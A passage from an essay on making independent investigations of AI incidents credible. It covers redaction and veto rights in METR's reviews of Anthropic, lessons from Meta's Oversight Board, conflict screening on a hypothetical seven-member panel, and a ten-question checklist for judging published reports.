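|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | METR's review of 20 October | Block the review or cut any part of it | Only what the developer allows |
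| Redaction right with a public statement | METR's review of 5 November | Remove any non-public information | Whether it removed anything, and whether this mattered to the findings |
| Editorial control for the investigators | The proposal by Charnock and colleagues | Point out errors and remove a few defined kinds of secret | All the findings, with any important gaps marked |

Anthropic did not use its veto in October. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to the wording and improved their method after hearing the company's comments. This does not show that the veto was harmless, because the public would probably never have heard of the review if Anthropic had blocked it. When a company has the power to block a review, the reviews that people know about will nearly always be ones the company found acceptable.

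METR had agreed to those terms before 15 October, when Anthropic announced that a six-person METR team would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic has no veto over publication of the team's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company kept the authority to require some redactions.

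The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had published its approach to risk assessment, including its transparency policy. METR applied the policy in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published that finding even though it was probably unwelcome to Anthropic, so a redaction right evidently doesn't stop all criticism from reaching the public.

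A company can still mislead readers without removing any findings. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said its researchers were working a good deal faster with AI's help, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR saw, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was defensible, but most people would have taken it to mean a figure well short of two. Investigators therefore need the right to publish a warning when a company's public wording gives the wrong impression, even if they can't reveal the evidence.

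Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed limiting redactions to material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. Under this proposal, described by Charnock and colleagues, a company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The commercial and privilege categories are too loose for an incident. Almost any serious failure is commercially sensitive, because customers may leave when they hear of it. A company can also create privileged material by having its lawyers hire the technical experts, as OpenAI's lawyers did with CrowdStrike. The terms should allow commercial redactions only for methods that a rival could copy, and should state that logs and timelines cannot be withheld just because a lawyer collected them.

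Readers should also be able to see where material has been removed. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, which the four participating companies had no right to approve, METR published a general assurance that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues point out that some supporting context had been removed without a mark at each omission. Adding a black bar with the reason printed on it would have taken almost no effort. Changes to drafts are harder to deal with because comments can soften a report without leaving a visible gap. When METR (2026) revised a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it published the original alongside the update, with an appendix on the differences. If it had been able to do the same at OpenAI, readers could have seen what the company's four rounds of comments had changed.

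Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let the developer block publication of the findings but still require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the work. More developers might agree to outside review on those terms. For an incident investigation, that benefit doesn't justify the clause, because the developer would be most tempted to use it when the findings were worst. The best argument for the clause is that using it would damage the developer's reputation, but a company facing a large lawsuit might prefer a week of bad headlines to a published account of its negligence.

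Cotra argues that reviewers should publish their evidence as well as their conclusions, which is especially relevant because the pool of investigators is small. If reviewers publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a careful team from a friendly one, and companies can hire the friendly one. Detailed evidence lets other scientists judge the reviewers. She acknowledges that METR didn't fully do this in its report on the Hugging Face breach, which described the methods but left out the instructions METR gave its AI assistants. A panel should publish such instructions unless they contain real secrets. It should also give the unredacted report to a public body that can keep it confidential, such as a legislative committee, so that someone outside the company can check whether the redactions were fair.

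### What happened to Meta's Oversight Board

The members of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, have unusually long experience of judging a technology company that funds their work. On 1 October 2026 they addressed an open letter to the people building AI. The title of the Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) sums up their position, and the board's history supports it.

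Meta gave its Oversight Board some strong protections. It funds the board through a trust that pays the members, it can't dismiss a member for a decision it dislikes, and it must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts. Yet in 2021 the board complained that the company had not been "fully forthcoming" about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. When Meta (then called Facebook) asked the board to review its suspension of Donald Trump, it didn't mention the programme, and it described it only after the board asked a question. A leak to the Wall Street Journal revealed the programme's scale.

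Secure pay and tenure made the members free to criticise the company, but they could not ask about something they didn't know existed. The rules for an AI panel should therefore require the developer to volunteer anything relevant, and a senior manager to sign a statement that it has done so. The NTSB already asks the parties to its investigations for something similar.

The board's scope was also limited, because Meta had to follow its decisions on individual posts but could still change the rules for all posts. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised the company for acting hastily and outside its usual procedure. An AI developer could similarly accept every finding about one incident and ignore the recommendations on training. It should have to publish a reply to each recommendation, with a date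 for the work or a reason for refusing.

Members can also resign. Schuett and colleagues recount that nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. A resignation attracts attention only if members can explain it, so a confidentiality agreement should never prevent them from resigning and saying why.

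### Screening an invented seven-seat panel

Suppose a power company buys an AI agent from a developer, and the agent cuts off power to 40,000 homes for a night. An engineer at the developer had warned a manager about the fault. A national academy appoints seven people to answer three questions: why the agent cut the power, whether the developer had tested the model properly, and whether the manager handled the warning properly. The quorum for each question is five members eligible to vote on it, and a finding needs four votes.

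| Member | Tie | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Retired judge, in the chair | An index fund that holds a little of the developer's largest investor | Stays |
| Career accident investigator | None | Stays |
| Professor of machine learning | A foundation pays a third of the laboratory's budget, and its founder owns shares in the developer | Stays, because the grant outlasts the inquiry; the academy publishes the tie |
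| Former engineer at the developer | Left 14 months ago, but holds shares that are impossible to sell | Leaves the panel and becomes a witness |
| Researcher at a testing group | The group tested this model before its release and hopes to test the next one | Withdraws from the question about testing |
| Security specialist | Close friend of the manager who received the warning | Withdraws from the question about the warning |
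| Outside critic | None, but once called the developer's safeguards reckless | Stays |

Six members remain. All six can vote on why the agent cut the power, and five can vote on each of the other questions, so the panel just meets its quorum. If one of those five falls ill, the panel can't vote on that question. A majority is also harder to reach, because four of the five must agree. The academy could require only a majority of those voting, but then three people could decide a question for a panel of seven.

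The loss of expertise is worse than the loss of votes. With the former engineer gone and the researcher from the testing group out of the room, the professor is the only machine-learning specialist left to judge whether the developer tested its model properly. Each decision in the table was sensible on its own, but together they leave the most technical question to the member with the most awkward remaining tie, a funder that owns shares in the developer.

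A stricter screen that removed everyone with any tie would have left only the accident investigator and the outside critic, too few for a quorum on any question. The academy should instead fill the engineer's seat with someone who has trained large models elsewhere and owns no shares in the developer or a direct rival. That would bring the panel back to seven votes on the first question and six on the others. The academy should also appoint two alternates at the start, at least one of them an expert on testing models. They would pass the same screen and hear all the evidence, but vote only when a member has withdrawn or is absent. If the votes still split evenly, the panel should publish both explanations rather than negotiate a vague compromise.

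### A checklist for a finished investigation

A reader can apply most of these rules to a published report in about an hour. Few investigations would do well on every point. Weak answers on evidence (questions 3 to 6) are the most serious, because even a frank and independent panel can't make up for records it never saw.

1. Did the appointing authority publish the members' ties, and its reasons for keeping each member, before the work began?
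2. Who set the scope, and did the investigators ever widen it? Look for the names or job titles of managers as well as the behaviour of the model.
3. When did the developer stop deleting records, and what had it already lost?
4. How did the investigators check that the records they received were complete?
5. Could they run the model that failed, or did they rely on the developer's tests?
6. Which AI model read the records for them, who made it, and how much did people check?
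7. Could the investigators choose whom to interview, and speak to them without a manager present?
8. Who could remove text, and did the investigators state whether the missing passages affected their conclusions?
9. Do the conclusions in the summary match the detailed evidence, and could members who disagreed publish their reasons?
10. Has the developer replied to each recommendation, and will anyone outside the company check the repairs?
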